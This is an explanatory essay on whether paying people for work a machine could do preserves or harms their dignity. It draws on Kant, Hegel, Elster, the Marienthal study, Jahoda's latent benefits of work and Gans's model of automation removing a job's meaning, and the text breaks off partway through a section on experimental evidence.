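# Dignity Arguments For and Against Preserving Human Labor After Automation

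## What is the dispute about?

Economists, philosophers and policymakers disagree about whether anyone should go on paying people to do jobs that a machine could do at least as well and at lower cost. Much of the disagreement is about dignity. Some people think such pay insults the worker, and others think losing the job does the worker more harm. Arguments about the worth of work go back at least to Plato, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor*, philosophers tend to return to them when working life changes.

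In an invented case, a clerk in an insurance office checks claim forms for $30,000 a year. The firm can now buy a machine that checks the same forms for $3,000 a year and makes fewer mistakes. The clerk gets three offers. The government will either pay the firm $27,000 a year to keep the clerk at the desk or send the clerk $30,000 a year with no conditions. A local hospital offers the clerk useful but unpaid work sitting with patients who have no visitors.

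The clerk's income is the same with the subsidy or the cash, so anyone who prefers one must think something besides money matters. The hospital work is still useful but unpaid.

The make-work objection is that the subsidy turns the clerk's job into make-work, which is undignified. Nine-tenths of the salary would buy nothing the firm could not get from the machine. Proponents of the objection would rather give the money openly than disguise it as a wage. The political theorist Jon Elster raised a version of it in 1988 against a right to work, meaning a claim on the state for paid employment.

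People who hold the intrinsic-value view think that working is good for the worker in ways that neither pay nor leisure can replace, so the cash would leave the clerk worse off than a job would. Susskind (2023) reports in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* that the economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that any amount of redistribution could give people the purpose they get from good jobs.

On the relational-value view, some work is worth more because one person does it for another. Few claimants care who or what reads a form, but someone whose house has just burned down may care a lot whether a person answers the telephone. The view might therefore justify preserving only part of the clerk's job.

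Defenders of the post-work view think that people can live as well or better without paid work if their income is secure. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2019 that the labour market in most developed countries makes work very bad for many people and is very hard to reform. Others add that family life, volunteering, religion and play can supply much of what people look for in a job.

Someone can hold more than one of these views. A person who accepts both the make-work objection and the intrinsic-value view will conclude that the clerk needs a real job, and that neither the subsidy nor the cash is enough. Susskind separates an income problem (how people get money if the labour market no longer provides it) from a meaning problem (what gives their lives purpose). A basic income, which is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no duty to work, solves the income problem. So does a job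 guarantee, a public programme that offers a paid job to everyone in a defined group who wants one. The two policies differ mainly over the meaning problem, and Susskind complains that their supporters seldom state their assumptions about it.

### Two senses of dignity

The word "dignity" causes a lot of trouble in this debate because its meaning has changed. English speakers mostly used it for high rank until about 1830 to 1850, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*. In 1948, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights referred to the "inherent dignity" of every member of the human family. Both uses are still current, so the word can mean either the worth that every person has regardless of what they do, or the social standing and self-respect that a person can gain or lose.

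People use "the dignity of work" to mean both that all work has dignity and that work's dignity depends on its conditions. Booker T. Washington, the Black American educator, wrote that tilling a field has as much dignity as writing a poem, which sounds like a claim about all work, whatever its prestige. But writers in the same tradition condemned slavery and exploitative jobs as work that failed to uplift anyone, so they also thought that bad conditions could make work less dignified.

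The classic account of worth comes from Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). Kant distinguished things that have a value, which an equivalent can replace, from things that have dignity, which are above all value and have no equivalent. He wrote that "Skill and diligence in labor have a market value", but he assigned dignity to morality, and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality, because a rational being can give itself moral laws and act on them. For Kant, such a being is an end in itself, and others must never treat it merely as a means.

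On this view, the machine is an equivalent for the clerk's skill at checking forms and costs a tenth as much, so the market value of that skill collapses. The clerk's dignity is unchanged because it never had a price and rests on the capacity to act on principle, which the clerk still has.

The view that people keep their dignity when they lose their work holds up fairly well against disputes about Kant and about dignity generally. The Kant scholar Oliver Sensen argues that Kant did not base the duty of respect on an inner value that people possess, but even on this reading the duty does not depend on what a person produces. Suzy Killmister argues that every kind of dignity can be harmed and that some harms destroy it. On Killmister's account, though, people have human dignity because they belong to the category "human", and losing a job does not change that. People would also keep their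 dignity if machines turned out to be rational agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes the argument that nobody would want to give up on human dignity just because whales or Martians proved to be rational too.

Automation cannot take away dignity in the sense of worth, and people who say it can are either mistaken or talking about something else. But it can damage a worker's self-respect and standing with other people, and it can worsen the way employers and governments treat the worker.

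A person's self-respect can differ from their standing with others. If the government keeps the subsidy secret, the clerk's neighbours go on thinking well of him, but he knows the truth and may think less of himself. If he gets cash instead, he may be content while his neighbours call him a scrounger. Standing also depends heavily on time and place. Susskind cites a law of ancient Thebes that barred people from public office unless they had kept out of trade for ten years, so working in trade there lowered a person's standing.

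Respectful treatment is a further issue, and people's worth is a reason for it. The philosopher Pablo Gilabert distinguishes "status dignity", which people have because of their valuable capacities, from "condition dignity", which they enjoy when others treat them as those capacities require. An employer who humiliates a worker violates the worker's status dignity but does not remove it. Both sides can use this distinction. Opponents of the subsidy say that pretending to need someone is disrespectful, while supporters say the same of discarding someone who wants to contribute.

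### Work, automatable work and make-work

Work includes more than paid jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on work defines it, roughly, as deliberately trying to produce goods that other people could enjoy or use. Raising children and nursing a sick parent count, paid or not, and so would the clerk's hours at the hospital. Leisure is different because its value depends on doing it yourself, so nobody can hire a substitute to sunbathe for them. A machine can take over work because the value of the product normally doesn't depend on who made it. Supporters of the relational-value view are in effect saying that for some work it does.

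Work is automatable if a machine could do it at least as well as a person and at lower cost. Make-work is paid activity whose main purpose is to occupy or pay the worker, because nobody needs the output or it would cost less to produce without the worker.

A job can be useful even if a machine could do it. If the clerk stopped checking forms and nothing took over, claims would go unpaid and people would suffer. By contrast, if a man whose job is to dig holes and fill them in again stopped, nobody would go without anything. Even with the machine on the market, a year of the clerk's labour saves the firm the $3,000 it would otherwise spend on the machine, though that is a small return on the clerk's time.

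A job can be automatable without being make-work. A firm may keep a clerk because it has not yet bought the machine that could replace them, or because its customers like dealing with a person. The job becomes make-work only when its main purpose is to pay the clerk or keep them occupied. The make-work objection therefore makes two claims, first that an automatable job is make-work and then that make-work is undignified, and a critic can reject either one.

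Machines already do a good deal of office work. In 2023 Susskind listed medical diagnosis, legal contracts and news reports among their tasks, and AI systems have become far more capable since. Mass unemployment has not followed. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), although that figure leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the labour force shrank by a million over the year. For now, the dispute is mostly about jobs that people still hold.

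### Marienthal and the latent benefits of work

Much of the thinking about what people lose when they lose a job goes back to a study of Marienthal, a factory settlement about twenty miles southeast of Vienna. Its textile works closed in 1929, and about three-quarters of the families came to depend on unemployment payments. A Viennese team led by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld studied the settlement from November 1931 to May 1932 (Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, *The Marienthal Study*). The team collected records on 478 families and detailed time sheets from eighty people (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

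*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, first published in 1933, gave evidence that unemployed workers were not rebelling as many activists and social scientists of the time had expected. Library loans fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had abolished its borrowing charge and enlarged its stock. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60 per cent between 1927 and 1930, despite a special low rate for the unemployed. The village park, once a source of pride, ran wild although almost everyone had time to look after it. Villagers also denounced each other more often for working while on relief. The authorities received 9 such denunciations in 1928–29 and 28 in 1930–31, of which 21 were unfounded.

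Near the end of their stay, the researchers noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often, so they hid with a stopwatch and measured the difference. They attributed it to the work of running a household, which the women still had after losing their pay.

The Marienthal study cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money, because nobody there had the clerk's offer of a full wage for no work. Relief came to about a quarter of normal wages, and the families whom the researchers classed as "unbroken" had noticeably more to live on than those in despair or apathy. Library books were free, which counts against the simplest explanation, that people gave up their old pastimes because they could not afford them. But hunger and worry may still have contributed. One woman who had given up reading told the researchers that "we have other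 problems these days".

Marie Jahoda, who wrote the main text of the book, turned these observations into a theory about fifty years later. She distinguished the manifest benefit of a job, which is pay, from five latent benefits that come with it although hardly anyone takes a job to get them. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, describe them as follows:

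- Time structure: a job divides up the day, the week and the year, which most people find hard to do for themselves.
- Social contact: it brings regular dealings with people outside the family.
- Collective purpose: it lets people feel useful to others, as part of something larger than themselves.
- Status: it brings a measure of respect, and almost any job brings more than unemployment does.
- Regular activity: it sets goals from outside, without which, Jahoda thought, people tend to be idle.

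Jahoda regarded these as psychological needs. Hobbies and volunteering could partly meet them, but in her view only employment met them fully and regularly enough to keep people well. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*, a study of a large German survey, includes a passage in which she wrote that unemployed people do not enjoy their leisure and lose their self-respect. If she was right, the cash offer is a bad deal for the clerk, however generous it is.

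Whether the subsidy is any better depends on the benefit in question. The clerk would keep the working hours, the colleagues and the activity even if the firm didn't need the forms checked by hand. Purpose and status are less certain, because they depend on what the clerk and other people believe about the job. Jahoda assumed that people could find some collective purpose in practically any employment. The make-work objection is, in effect, that this isn't true of jobs that exist for the worker's sake.

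Jahoda had faced a harsher version of the choice. When she went back to Marienthal late in 1933, Austria's new authoritarian government was forcing unemployed people into a so-called Voluntary Work Service. She opposed almost everything else the regime did but supported this, writing to Lazarsfeld that "only the provision of any work could counter the resignation". This was her judgement after a visit, not a finding of the study, and Marienthal had no job guarantee that could test it until some ninety years later.

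## Is being paid for work a machine could do a form of charity?

Jahoda thought that almost any job was better than none. The make-work objection is that a job kept going for the worker's sake can be worse than an open handout. Elster gave the objection its modern form in 1988, but half of it was already in Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1820).

### Hegel's dilemma

Hegel wanted to explain why rich societies produced a class of desperate people. He thought poor people became a "rabble" only when they also lost the self-respect that makes someone insist on living by "his own work and effort". In section 245 of the *Philosophy of Right*, he considered two remedies and rejected both.

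The rich, or wealthy foundations such as hospitals and monasteries, could support the poor directly, but Hegel thought that living without working would offend their feeling of independence and self-respect. Society could instead give them work, but that would increase production, and Hegel thought the trouble was already too much production and too few consumers. He had no remedy of his own at this point. He remarked that in Scotland the most direct measure had turned out to be leaving the poor to beg in the streets.

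Hegel's case against creating work is weaker than his case against handouts. Anderson (2001), in *Hegel's Implicit View on How to Solve the Problem of Poverty*, quotes a lecture in which Hegel argued that productivity outruns consumers' needs until "even those who work hard cannot earn their bread". Hegel was thinking partly of mechanisation, so his argument is close to the modern worry about automation. But Anderson calls talk of overproduction across a whole economy misleading at best. A country can easily make too many hats, but it is harder to see how it could make more of everything than its people would buy if they had the money, and paying poor people to work gives them money.

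The clerk's subsidy avoids this problem anyway because it adds no goods, since the firm gets the same claim forms checked whether it uses the clerk or the machine. And in section 245 only the handout offends self-respect, while created work fails because nobody buys the product, so anyone who thinks the clerk's subsidised job is undignified needs a further argument.

### Elster, Kildal and Desmond

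Elster's argument uses the idea of states that come about only through actions taken for other ends, which he defines in *States that are essentially by-products*. Trying to produce these states prevents them. People who try hard to fall asleep, for example, tend to stay awake.

In "Is There (or Should There Be) a Right to Work?" (1988), Elster argued that jobs created to give people self-respect fail to do so. People get self-respect from work because they are doing something that others want done. An insurance firm hires a clerk to get its forms checked, and the clerk's self-respect is a side effect. If a government creates a job to produce that self-respect, the worker no longer has the usual reason for it.

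Elster also doubted that a state could guarantee good jobs. According to Quartz's *The idea that everyone should have a job is so common*, he thought a right to work was feasible only if the jobs were fairly unskilled, labour-intensive and short-term, and that such jobs would not satisfy people's wish to contribute to others' lives. This worry is reasonable for emergency public works, but it applies much less to the clerk, who would keep an existing permanent job.

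In *The Social Basis of Self-Respect* (1998), written when unemployment was a major problem in Europe, Nanna Kildal compared a legally binding right to employment with an unconditional right to an income, focusing on how each would affect self-respect. Kildal concluded that the benefits people associate with paid work are a better argument for a basic income than for guaranteed jobs. This makes sense if guaranteeing a job destroys those benefits.

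The philosopher Jordan Desmond (2025), in *Against the Right to Work, for the Right to Contribute*, gives a reason to think that being paid for such work might be a form of charity. Desmond starts from the theory that people have a right to something when their interest in it is strong enough to put a duty on others. Any such right must pass an efficacy test, meaning that fulfilling the duty must make a significant difference to that interest. Some proposed rights fail because the benefit loses its value when others have a duty to provide it. Many people want romantic love, for example, but a declaration of love from someone who has a duty to make it does little for them. Desmond thinks a guaranteed job has the same problem, because self-esteem depends largely on the esteem of others, who may not esteem work they regard as a government handout.

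Desmond admits that this argument is partly conjecture and applies only where people look down on handouts. It also covers only self-esteem. Desmond thinks a guaranteed job could still give people company and a chance to develop their abilities, although jobs stable and interesting enough to do so might cost the state far too much. So the argument casts doubt only on the status, and perhaps the sense of purpose, that Jahoda thought a job gives.

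### The argument in steps

Combining these writers and applying them to automatable work gives the following argument:

1. If a machine could do a job at least as well for less, whatever the worker earns above the cost of the machine buys nothing that anyone needs.
2. Money that buys nothing is a gift, even if it arrives as a wage.
3. A job supports someone's self-respect and standing because other people want the work done.
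4. People stop seeing a job that way once they know that it exists for the worker's sake.
5. The worker and the neighbours will find out unless someone deceives them, and deceiving them is a worse insult than the gift.
6. So a job preserved for the sake of the worker's dignity cannot supply that dignity, and an open gift of money would be more respectful.

"Dignity" here means self-respect and standing. The argument gives no reason to think that a subsidy reduces anyone's worth as a person.

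### What the wage buys

When the government pays $27,000 of the clerk's $30,000, it is making a transfer. The philosopher Michael Howard (2005), in *Basic Income and Job Guarantees*, treats a public job guarantee as a 100 per cent wage subsidy. On that scale, the clerk's subsidy is 90 per cent. Such jobs do not pay for themselves, and Howard points out that the money could instead go to a higher basic income, health care, education or better conditions in other jobs. He sets aside public jobs that meet a public need or cover their own costs, because hardly anyone objects to those.

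But a wage is not a gift just because a cheaper substitute exists. Suppose that, before anyone built the machine, another applicant would have checked the forms for $25,000. The firm kept paying the clerk $30,000 because it trusted him and did not want the trouble of replacing him. Nobody would call the extra $5,000 a year charity. Firms often pay more than the lowest available price, out of habit or loyalty or because a union bargained well.

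The claim that the extra money buys nothing is convincing only when someone pays it for the worker's sake. The subsidy is paid for that reason, but a firm that chooses to keep the clerk usually has other reasons.

### Gifts, rights and insurance

Even a real transfer need not be charity. People whose houses burn down may receive far more from their insurer than they paid in premiums, but the money isn't charity, because they have a claim to it. A government could likewise treat the clerk's subsidy as insurance against automation, which all workers pay for through their taxes and any of them might need.

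The political theorist Donald Moon took up Hegel's dilemma in his chapter *The Moral Basis of the Democratic Welfare State*. As Adeyanju (2023) explains in *Revisiting Donald Moon on the Moral Basis of the Democratic Welfare State*, Moon argued that people can have a legal right to welfare and still feel stigmatised when they use it, because self-esteem depends on living up to a standard of independence. Moon preferred other arrangements, including social insurance, to which recipients contribute. Adeyanju replies that everyone depends on others for part of their life without being worth any less, and that nobody should be embarrassed to claim what others have a duty to provide.

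Much of this disagreement comes from the two senses of dignity. Adeyanju is right that dependence does not reduce anyone's worth, but Moon's point is about self-esteem, and people can know they are entitled to money and still hate taking it. A subsidy that workers can claim by law is not charity, but a milder objection still holds, because the clerk has not earned most of the pay and may mind that.

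### Effort and usefulness

Whether a subsidised wage counts as earned depends on what people respect about working. The economist Robert Solow argued in his Tanner Lectures that replacing some or all welfare payments with wages would let recipients feel self-reliant and reassure taxpayers that nobody was exploiting their altruism. If self-reliance comes from effort, a subsidised clerk who works the same hours and checks the same forms as other clerks has as much claim to it as anyone. But so does a man who digs holes and fills them in, so the objection to make-work holds only if self-respect depends on usefulness.

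The economists Karine Nyborg and Kjell Arne Brekke, in *Selfish Bakers, Caring Nurses*, model workers who want to be important to others. Many of these workers are worse off when they lose their jobs, even if benefits replace all their income. This could explain why the clerk might turn down the cash, but it does not help the case for make-work, because a job that matters to nobody would not satisfy the wish to be important. The model also assumes this wish, so it is not evidence that real workers have it.

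The hole-digger example is a better reason to think usefulness matters, because most people would probably find that job humiliating, however well it paid and however hard they dug. Effort probably matters too, since people tend to think better of a mediocre plumber who tries than of one who doesn't.

Work is also only one source of self-respect. Howard, following the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, notes that people also find achievement and recognition in their families, their communities and politics. A clerk with a full life outside the office might not much mind what the neighbours think of his job, or losing it.

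### Does the reason for a job spoil it?

The charity argument depends mostly on the claim that a job loses its value once people know it exists for the worker's sake, and there is little evidence for that claim.

Elster's point about by-products is more convincing about the worker than about the government. A clerk who checked forms only to feel self-respect would probably not feel much. But a teacher can set a problem purely to build a pupil's confidence, and the pupil gains confidence by concentrating on the problem. Similarly, the government can subsidize the job for the sake of the clerk's self-respect while he concentrates on the forms. This goes wrong if he comes to believe that the forms are a pretext, but they are real claims, and people get their money after he has checked them. An opponent will correctly object that they would have got it just as quickly from the machine, but that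 objection applies to any work a machine could do, subsidized or not.

In a footnote, Desmond gives an exception to the comparison with love. Parents have a duty to love their children, and their love still does the children good. So a duty does not always spoil what it requires, and a job is not obviously more like a declaration of romantic love than like parental care. Employment already involves many duties. Courts in some countries can order a firm to take back someone it dismissed unfairly, and the job may still be worth a great deal to that person even though the firm was forced to give it back.

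Guaranteed jobs are rare, so Desmond borrows evidence from preferential hiring, in which employers favour members of a particular group. The psychologist Madeline Heilman and colleagues found that this can lower the beneficiaries' opinion of themselves, and that other people may attach a "stigma of incompetence" to them. The finding does not transfer well to the clerk. In preferential hiring, people suspect that the person hired cannot do a job that everyone agrees is needed, whereas people accept that the clerk can check forms but doubt that anyone needs him to. A favoured applicant has also beaten a rival who may resent it, while a job guarantee is open to everyone in the group. The research does support part of Desmond's case, since it suggests that how someone got a job can affect what others think of them.

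The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1992), in *Disability and the Right to Work*, defended government-subsidised jobs for disabled people and considered whether such jobs would bring social respect. According to Desmond, Kavka replied that even if a guaranteed job does less for self-esteem than a job won on merit, it surely does more than having no job. Desmond reports that Kavka also argued that people judge workers mainly by what they contribute on the job, and less by how they got it.

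The comparison with having no job is a good answer for Hegel's paupers or the unemployed of Marienthal. It is a weaker answer for the clerk, because he could receive $30,000 in cash and do useful unpaid work at the hospital. Kavka himself allowed that unpaid work might satisfy a disabled person's right to work if it drew on the person's skills and they had enough money from elsewhere.

Kavka's point about performance is stronger. Colleagues who see the clerk catch a mistake that would have cost a widow her payment are unlikely to think first about who funds his salary. The reply is weaker where the worker's contribution is tiny or invisible, and Desmond expects the loss of esteem to be worst in those jobs. Desmond does not try to refute either reply, and relies instead on the separate argument that a right to contribute would bring the same benefits at lower cost.

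Richard Arneson's *Is Work Special* (1990) also defended guaranteed jobs against the self-respect objection, in his case for able-bodied poor people who are persistently unemployed. One of his reasons could make the problem worse. He argued that offering jobs instead of cash screens out "nonneedy bohemians", presumably people who could support themselves but would rather not. A job offered for that reason is partly a test of whether the applicant deserves help, and a worker who knows this has some reason to feel insulted.

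### Hiding the subsidy

The argument depends on people knowing why the job exists, so a government might try to hide the subsidy. Van Parijs warns that subsidies that conspicuously single out unskilled workers' jobs would harm self-respect. Howard thinks governments could arguably avoid this by, for example, cutting taxes for every employer of low-paid workers, which would save some jobs without revealing which ones.

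A secret deal is much worse. Suppose the government pays the firm the $27,000 on condition that it never tells the clerk. He works for ten years believing that the firm needs him, and then he finds the agreement in a filing cabinet. He will probably feel worse than if someone had offered him the cash at the start. He might also have trained as a nurse if he had known at 35 that his skill no longer had a market, and that is harder at 45. The officials meant to be kind, but they took a decision about his life away from him, which is disrespectful even if he never finds out.

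People who want to be needed usually want it to be true, and few would choose to have everyone around them pretend. So a clerk who never finds out that a machine could do the job may still lack something they want, even if their career seems good to them.

A government can put a subsidy in a public law without labelling the people who benefit. A fair test is whether the arrangement would still work if the clerk read the law. The general tax cut probably passes, because he would learn little about his own job from it, while the secret agreement fails because it depends on his ignorance.

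The government has to tell people about a job guarantee, so the make-work objection applies more strongly to job guarantees than to quiet protection for existing jobs. This is awkward for anyone who objects mainly to pretence, because the job guarantee is the more honest of the two policies.

### Farmers and steelworkers

Governments already protect many jobs that someone else could do more cheaply. A tariff on imported steel keeps some domestic steelworkers' jobs from going abroad, and steel buyers pay for this through higher prices. Farm subsidies keep some uncompetitive farms in business. If the clerk's wage is partly charity, a steelworker's seems to be too. Yet people seldom call it charity, and farmers and steelworkers are often proud of their work.

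Those who object that such pay is charity can say the same of farm subsidies and tariffs. Economists who favour free trade might agree. But that view implies that many respected workers are mistaken in their self-respect.

They can also say that these policies have other purposes, such as securing the supply of food or of steel for weapons, and sometimes that is true. But a government might also have other reasons to keep the clerk, such as having someone who can spot the machine's errors. If that is the main reason, the job is not make-work.

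Or they can say that the support goes to the product, not the person. A farmer sells wheat at a protected price and never has to apply for a job as a farmer. This is probably the real difference, but accepting it means conceding that the same sum could protect one worker's standing and damage another's, depending on how the government pays it.

The comparison suggests that people can keep their self-respect in jobs that depend on subsidies, at least when the product is useful and the subsidy is indirect. It does not refute the objection, because farmers might feel differently if every loaf carried a label showing how much taxpayers had given them.

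### What the objection predicts

Much of the argument depends on how workers and the people around them react to created or protected jobs, and reasoning alone cannot settle that. Desmond says that there is little data, because there have been so few guaranteed jobs. But the make-work objection does imply some things that Kavka and Solow would not expect:

| Comparison | If the make-work objection is right | If Kavka or Solow is right |
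|---|---|---|
| People in created jobs and similar people with the same income and no job | Self-esteem and standing are no higher in the created jobs, though routine and company may be better | Self-esteem is higher in the created jobs |
| Subsidised and ordinary workers doing identical tasks | Others think less of the subsidised workers | Others think about as well of both if they do the job equally well |
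| Workers who know that their job exists for their sake and workers who do not | Those who know have clearly lower self-respect | There is little difference as long as the work is useful |

Everyone in this dispute expects useful created jobs to benefit people more than useless ones, so good results from a useful programme would not show who is right. The evidence against Elster and Desmond would be much stronger if a programme paid people for pointless tasks and still raised their self-esteem above that of people given the same money without working.

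Most comparisons are between people in created jobs and unemployed people who have less money. If the people in created jobs are happier, the extra income may be the reason. The Marienthal study had the same problem. Programmes also tend to attract people who like the idea of them. Someone who would feel humiliated by a created job can often refuse it, and would then be missing from a survey of participants.

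## Does a job lose its meaning once a machine can do it?

The make-work objection concerns jobs that somebody keeps going for the worker's sake. In most jobs that a machine could do, the employer instead keeps the worker because the machine costs more or because nobody has got round to buying it. Some economists and philosophers think that even these workers can lose part of what made their jobs worth having when a capable machine appears, although the jobs are preserved with the same pay and tasks.

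The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo argues that people will keep doing most work even when AI could do it, because most of it is not important enough to automate, according to Fortune (2026).

### Gans's model

In *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models the claim that a job loses meaning once a machine can do it. Besides pay, workers in his model care about producing something useful and about knowing that their own performance made a difference. When a machine can do the task, the product is just as useful, but it no longer depends on the worker. The job loses some of the meaning that came from making a difference, even if the machine is never used.

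In an invented example, a hospital employs a translator to put its patient leaflets into Polish. She would want $120 a day if the leaflets would have existed without her, but she accepts $100 because knowing that they depend on her is worth $20 a day to her. Then a company builds a machine that translates the leaflets just as well for $110 a day.

If the translator felt the same about her job as before, the hospital would keep her, because she costs $10 less than the machine. But she now knows that patients would get their leaflets without her, so she is no longer willing to work for $20 less. She wants $120 to stay, and the hospital buys the machine. The machine has not improved or become cheaper. The hospital replaces her only because the machine's existence raised the wage she requires.

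Suppose a machine could do a hospital translator's job for $140 a day. The hospital keeps the translator and pays her $120, which is $20 more than before. Patients read the same leaflets, translated by the same person, and the only other change is that she has lost something she used to value in the work. The hospital's extra $20 leaves her as well off as before, but it compensates her for the loss without undoing it.

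### When pay does not adjust

Employers do not usually rewrite contracts because someone has invented a machine. Gans says that when contracts stay the same, the workers already in the job bear the loss, up to their "rent", the amount by which their pay exceeds the least they would accept.

Suppose the translator's contract pays $115 for a job she would have done for $100, which gives her a rent of $15, the amount above the least she would accept. The invention takes away $20 of the job's meaning to her, so she now needs $120 to do it. She loses the whole $15 and will leave unless the hospital adds $5. A colleague who is paid $130 loses the full $20 but stays, because she is still $10 better off than she would be elsewhere. The largest losses therefore fall on people with good contracts and no equally good job to go to.

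The prediction that workers will ask for more money once a machine can do their job assumes that they can always find another job as good as their current one. Otherwise, the translator in the example might fear losing her job and accept less. If many employers bought machines at once, she might not find an equally good job, and she could then lose both pay and meaning.

### Why a harmful invention can be profitable

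Suppose again that the machine costs $110 a day to run, and that its developer also charges hospitals a fee. A translator now wants $120 a day, so the developer can charge up to $10. If it charges the full $10, the hospital pays $120 a day instead of the $100 it used to pay. The hospital is then $20 a day worse off, the developer is $10 better off, and the translator finds another job as good as her old one. Together they are $10 a day worse off, even before counting the cost of developing the machine.

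The hospital cannot avoid the higher pay by refusing to buy the machine, because the translator would still want $120 to stay. All of the developer's income from the fee comes from the meaning that the invention removed. The developer can collect it only if the translator requires more pay because of that loss. If she stayed for $100, the hospital would have no reason to pay for the machine.

Gans argues that this can steer developers towards the wrong inventions. A data-entry job might pay $120 a day because it never gave anyone a sense of making a difference. A machine that did that job for $110 would save $10 a day, whereas the translation machine wastes $10 a day. The developer can charge the same $10 for either, so it will choose the translation machine if that one is slightly easier to build.

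Tasks that give workers a sense of agency or happiness may be more exposed to AI than others, according to *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). This fits Gans's prediction but only weakly supports it, because AI systems may be good at the kinds of writing and planning that people happen to enjoy.

Gans has revised the paper since July 2026. In the first version, Gans put more weight on publicity, arguing that a developer could profit by demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it because the demonstration made human work seem less valuable. In the current version, the invention itself causes the harm. Some employers that never buy the machine still have to pay their workers more or see them enjoy the job less, and inventors have no reason to take that into account. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a decision an externality.

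SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), an account of the first version, notes that Gans counts meaning as a benefit even when it rests on a false belief. If another machine could have translated the leaflets for years without the translator knowing, a demonstration would take away a comforting mistake. She would lose something, but less than if the leaflets had really depended on her, for the same reason that few people would want their employer to hide a subsidy from them.

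### The achievement gap

Philosophers had already described a related loss. In 2020, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argued that automation can leave people in work but with less to be proud of. They define an achievement as an outcome of coordinated human activity that can be linked to the efforts of individual people. How much of an achievement it is depends on four things:

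- How valuable the outcome is, although even a neutral one can count.
- How far the person brought it about by something other than luck. A lottery winner did buy the ticket, but did not achieve the wealth.
- How much the person committed to it, in effort, time, attention or stress.
- How voluntary the commitment was.

Workers whom a machine replaces entirely lose any chance of achievement in that job. Danaher and Nyholm focus more on people who stay and work alongside machines. Some maintain the machines, and Danaher and Nyholm compare them to a touring musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but less valuable than the performance. Others follow a machine's instructions, like warehouse workers who take a route that an algorithm planned. In both cases the worker's own task becomes less valuable, the machine contributes more to the result, and the worker often has to commit less. Danaher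 and Nyholm put little weight on voluntariness, because people can achieve things they didn't choose to do. An amateur forced at gunpoint to run a marathon, for example, still achieves a lot by finishing.

They accept that someone who designs a product and supervises the machines that build it may still achieve a great deal. But they think few workers will get such jobs, and that even those who do may lose some credit. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, found moves that surprised its designers, who therefore could not take credit for them.

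The argument that automation deprives workers of achievement depends on which tasks the machine takes over. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents and can use that time to understand what a client wants. That lawyer probably achieves more than before. Lucas Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, argues that Danaher and Nyholm's thesis is ambiguous, and that a weak version is only the claim that automation may create achievement gaps. Few people would deny the weak version, but it is much harder to show that workers as a whole lose more chances to achieve things than they gain.

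The achievement gap also does not support the claim that being replaceable is in itself a loss. Danaher and Nyholm's argument applies only if someone uses the machine. If the hospital keeps the translator and she goes on translating by hand, her leaflets are as valuable as ever, her skill still produces them, and they take her as much effort. By all four measures, she achieves what she did before.

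Anyone who wants to preserve jobs for the sake of achievement should care about which tasks people keep. An insurance clerk achieves more by checking claim forms himself than by restarting the machine that checks them each time it jams, even if the government pays him the same for both.

An unused machine could reduce a worker's achievement in one way, by making his effort seem arbitrary. Danaher and Nyholm accept that people earn no extra credit for making a task arbitrarily harder. People don't admire an accountant for refusing to use a calculator, for example. The translator has a good reason to work by hand, because he costs $100 a day and the machine costs $110. The clerk costs ten times as much as his machine, so his effort starts to look arbitrary unless his employer or customers have some other reason to want a person.

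### Most workers were already replaceable

Someone else could already do most people's jobs. A nurse who works a night shift knows that a colleague would have covered it if she had not, but she does not conclude that her work was meaningless. If being replaceable made a job meaningless, very few jobs would have had much meaning even before automation.

Gans's model can account for some of this. As SmarterArticles explains, workers in the model judge the difference they make against what they believe would have happened without them, which may include a mediocre colleague doing the job. So the $20 that the translator attached to making a difference already allows for the chance that the hospital would have found somebody else, and automation takes away only that amount. On this reading, the loss is large for people who are hard to replace, such as the only doctor on an island, and small for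 the many workers whose employer could fill the job within a week.

People also may not care much whether the result would have happened without them. Suppose two lifeguards see a child drowning, and the nearer one dives in and saves him a second before the other would have. The child would have lived either way, but the first lifeguard did save him, and his parents are right to thank her. She can be proud of the rescue, and she would have as much reason to be proud if a rescue drone had been there instead of a second lifeguard.

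Gans's defenders have a better reply: people's time is scarce. A colleague who covers the nurse's shift gives up a night's rest or the chance to look after someone else. By working on Tuesday, the nurse saves another person a night's work, so she contributes a lot even though she is replaceable. Being replaceable by a cheap machine is worse than being replaceable by a person, because the insurance clerk saves only the $3,000 a year that the machine would cost.

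But this reply works only when the machine is cheap. By turning up, the translator saves the hospital $110 a day in machine costs, which is more than her wage. If she concludes that she no longer makes a difference, she has overlooked that saving. Her loss of meaning is real to her, but it rests partly on a mistake that a manager might be able to correct. The clerk has less reason to think he is mistaken.

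### Evidence that machines affect meaning

An experiment in Nikolova, Milanova and Wang's *When AI Does the Work* (2026) comes close to testing whether machines differ from human substitutes. The researchers surveyed 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands, in samples designed to represent each country. Participants read that many people do not drink enough water, then judged three slogans for a public campaign. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told a randomly chosen group that an AI system had written them and told the rest that a human professional had.

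People who thought an AI had written the slogans found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. They were also less likely to accept an invitation to write their own slogan, by 3.4 percentage points, or 13 per cent of the average rate. This difference came mainly from the Dutch sample.

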